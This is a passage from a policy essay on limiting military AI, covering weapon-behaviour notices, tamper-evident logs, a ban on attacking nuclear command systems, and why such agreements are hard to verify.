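A can reduce this conflict by choosing carefully what to publish. If A had announced that its destroyer's air defence might fire at anything within two miles, B could have kept its patrol aircraft further away. B did not need to know which radar pattern the software classifies as a missile, and that knowledge would have helped it disguise a real one. A may not know exactly how software trained on data will behave, but it can add a simple written rule that blocks firing beyond two miles whatever the software recommends.

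Whether such a notice reduces the danger depends on how B responds. Suppose B's craft stray too close by mistake ten times a year and probe the defences another ten times. If each mistake has a 5 per cent chance of killing someone and each probe a 1 per cent chance, the expected number of fatal incidents is 0.6 a year. If the notice cuts the mistakes to two but encourages B to probe 20 times, the figure falls to 0.3. If probes also carried a 5 per cent risk, the same changes would raise the figure from 1.0 to 1.1.

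A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for giving notice without revealing how a weapon works. Each side agreed to tell the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to name the launch and impact areas. Each could then watch for the launch and check whether the notice was accurate. But a rival cannot see whether a ship is on automatic, so a government might give false notice to bluff or to prepare an excuse.

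A could make its logs more convincing without disclosing them in advance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them each day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file. It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but if anyone later changed a single entry, the file would no longer match it. After the shooting, A could show the relevant log to B or to a neutral inspector, who could confirm that nobody had changed it since A published the fingerprint. A would still have to reveal some secrets to do this, and the check would not expose a log that was false when the ship recorded it.

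### Putting some targets off limits

Governments could also agree not to attack each other's nuclear command, or the sensors and networks that leaders rely on to know what is happening. This would address leaders' fear of losing control of their forces in the first hours of a war. It would also help the attacker, because leaders who have lost contact with their forces cannot order them to stop. A broader agreement could ban false information aimed at those leaders. Shanahan expects adversaries to fake recordings of officials and manipulate the indicators that analysts use to warn of an attack.

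It is hard to decide what such a list should include. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, not counting the ordinary sensors and networks that feed them. A short list would leave out much of what a president relies on, but one that included every radar and data centre with some connection to a nuclear decision would forbid much of ordinary warfare, and no armed force would keep to it.

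Opponents can also argue that a list favors whichever side depends more on the listed systems, and tempts governments to shield conventional headquarters by placing them alongside nuclear ones. An agreement could protect only nuclear sites that a government names and uses for no other purpose, but naming them would give the other side a list of targets if the agreement failed.

The same complaint applies to rules requiring human approval, which slow down a government that obeys them and let one that cheats act faster. Liao says that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their adversaries. Bessent replied that the Shenzhen agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but offered no way of checking it. The complaint is weaker for nuclear launches, because a state confident in its second-strike capability gives up little by keeping people in charge. In missile defence,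 a rule requiring approval for each interceptor would put states that obeyed it at a considerable disadvantage, and they would be tempted to break it.

Verification is even harder for attacks on networks. A program that B plants in A's command system to gather information may look the same as one meant to destroy the system, and neither side wants to reveal what it has already planted. Shanahan thinks formal agreements are unlikely soon, even on the narrower matter of keeping AI out of nuclear launches. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

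A limit can survive without inspectors if each side would want to keep it anyway. Suppose that blinding B's nuclear command would raise A's chance of winning a conventional war by ten percentage points and the chance of nuclear war by two. The attack would make sense only if A's leaders thought nuclear war was less than five times as bad as losing the conventional war. Most leaders would presumably hold back, and B could work this out without seeing any of A's software. But if A's leaders believe that nuclear war is coming whatever they do, or that a blinded B could not retaliate, they might see the attack as their best protection. A promise that nobody can check would probably not stop them.
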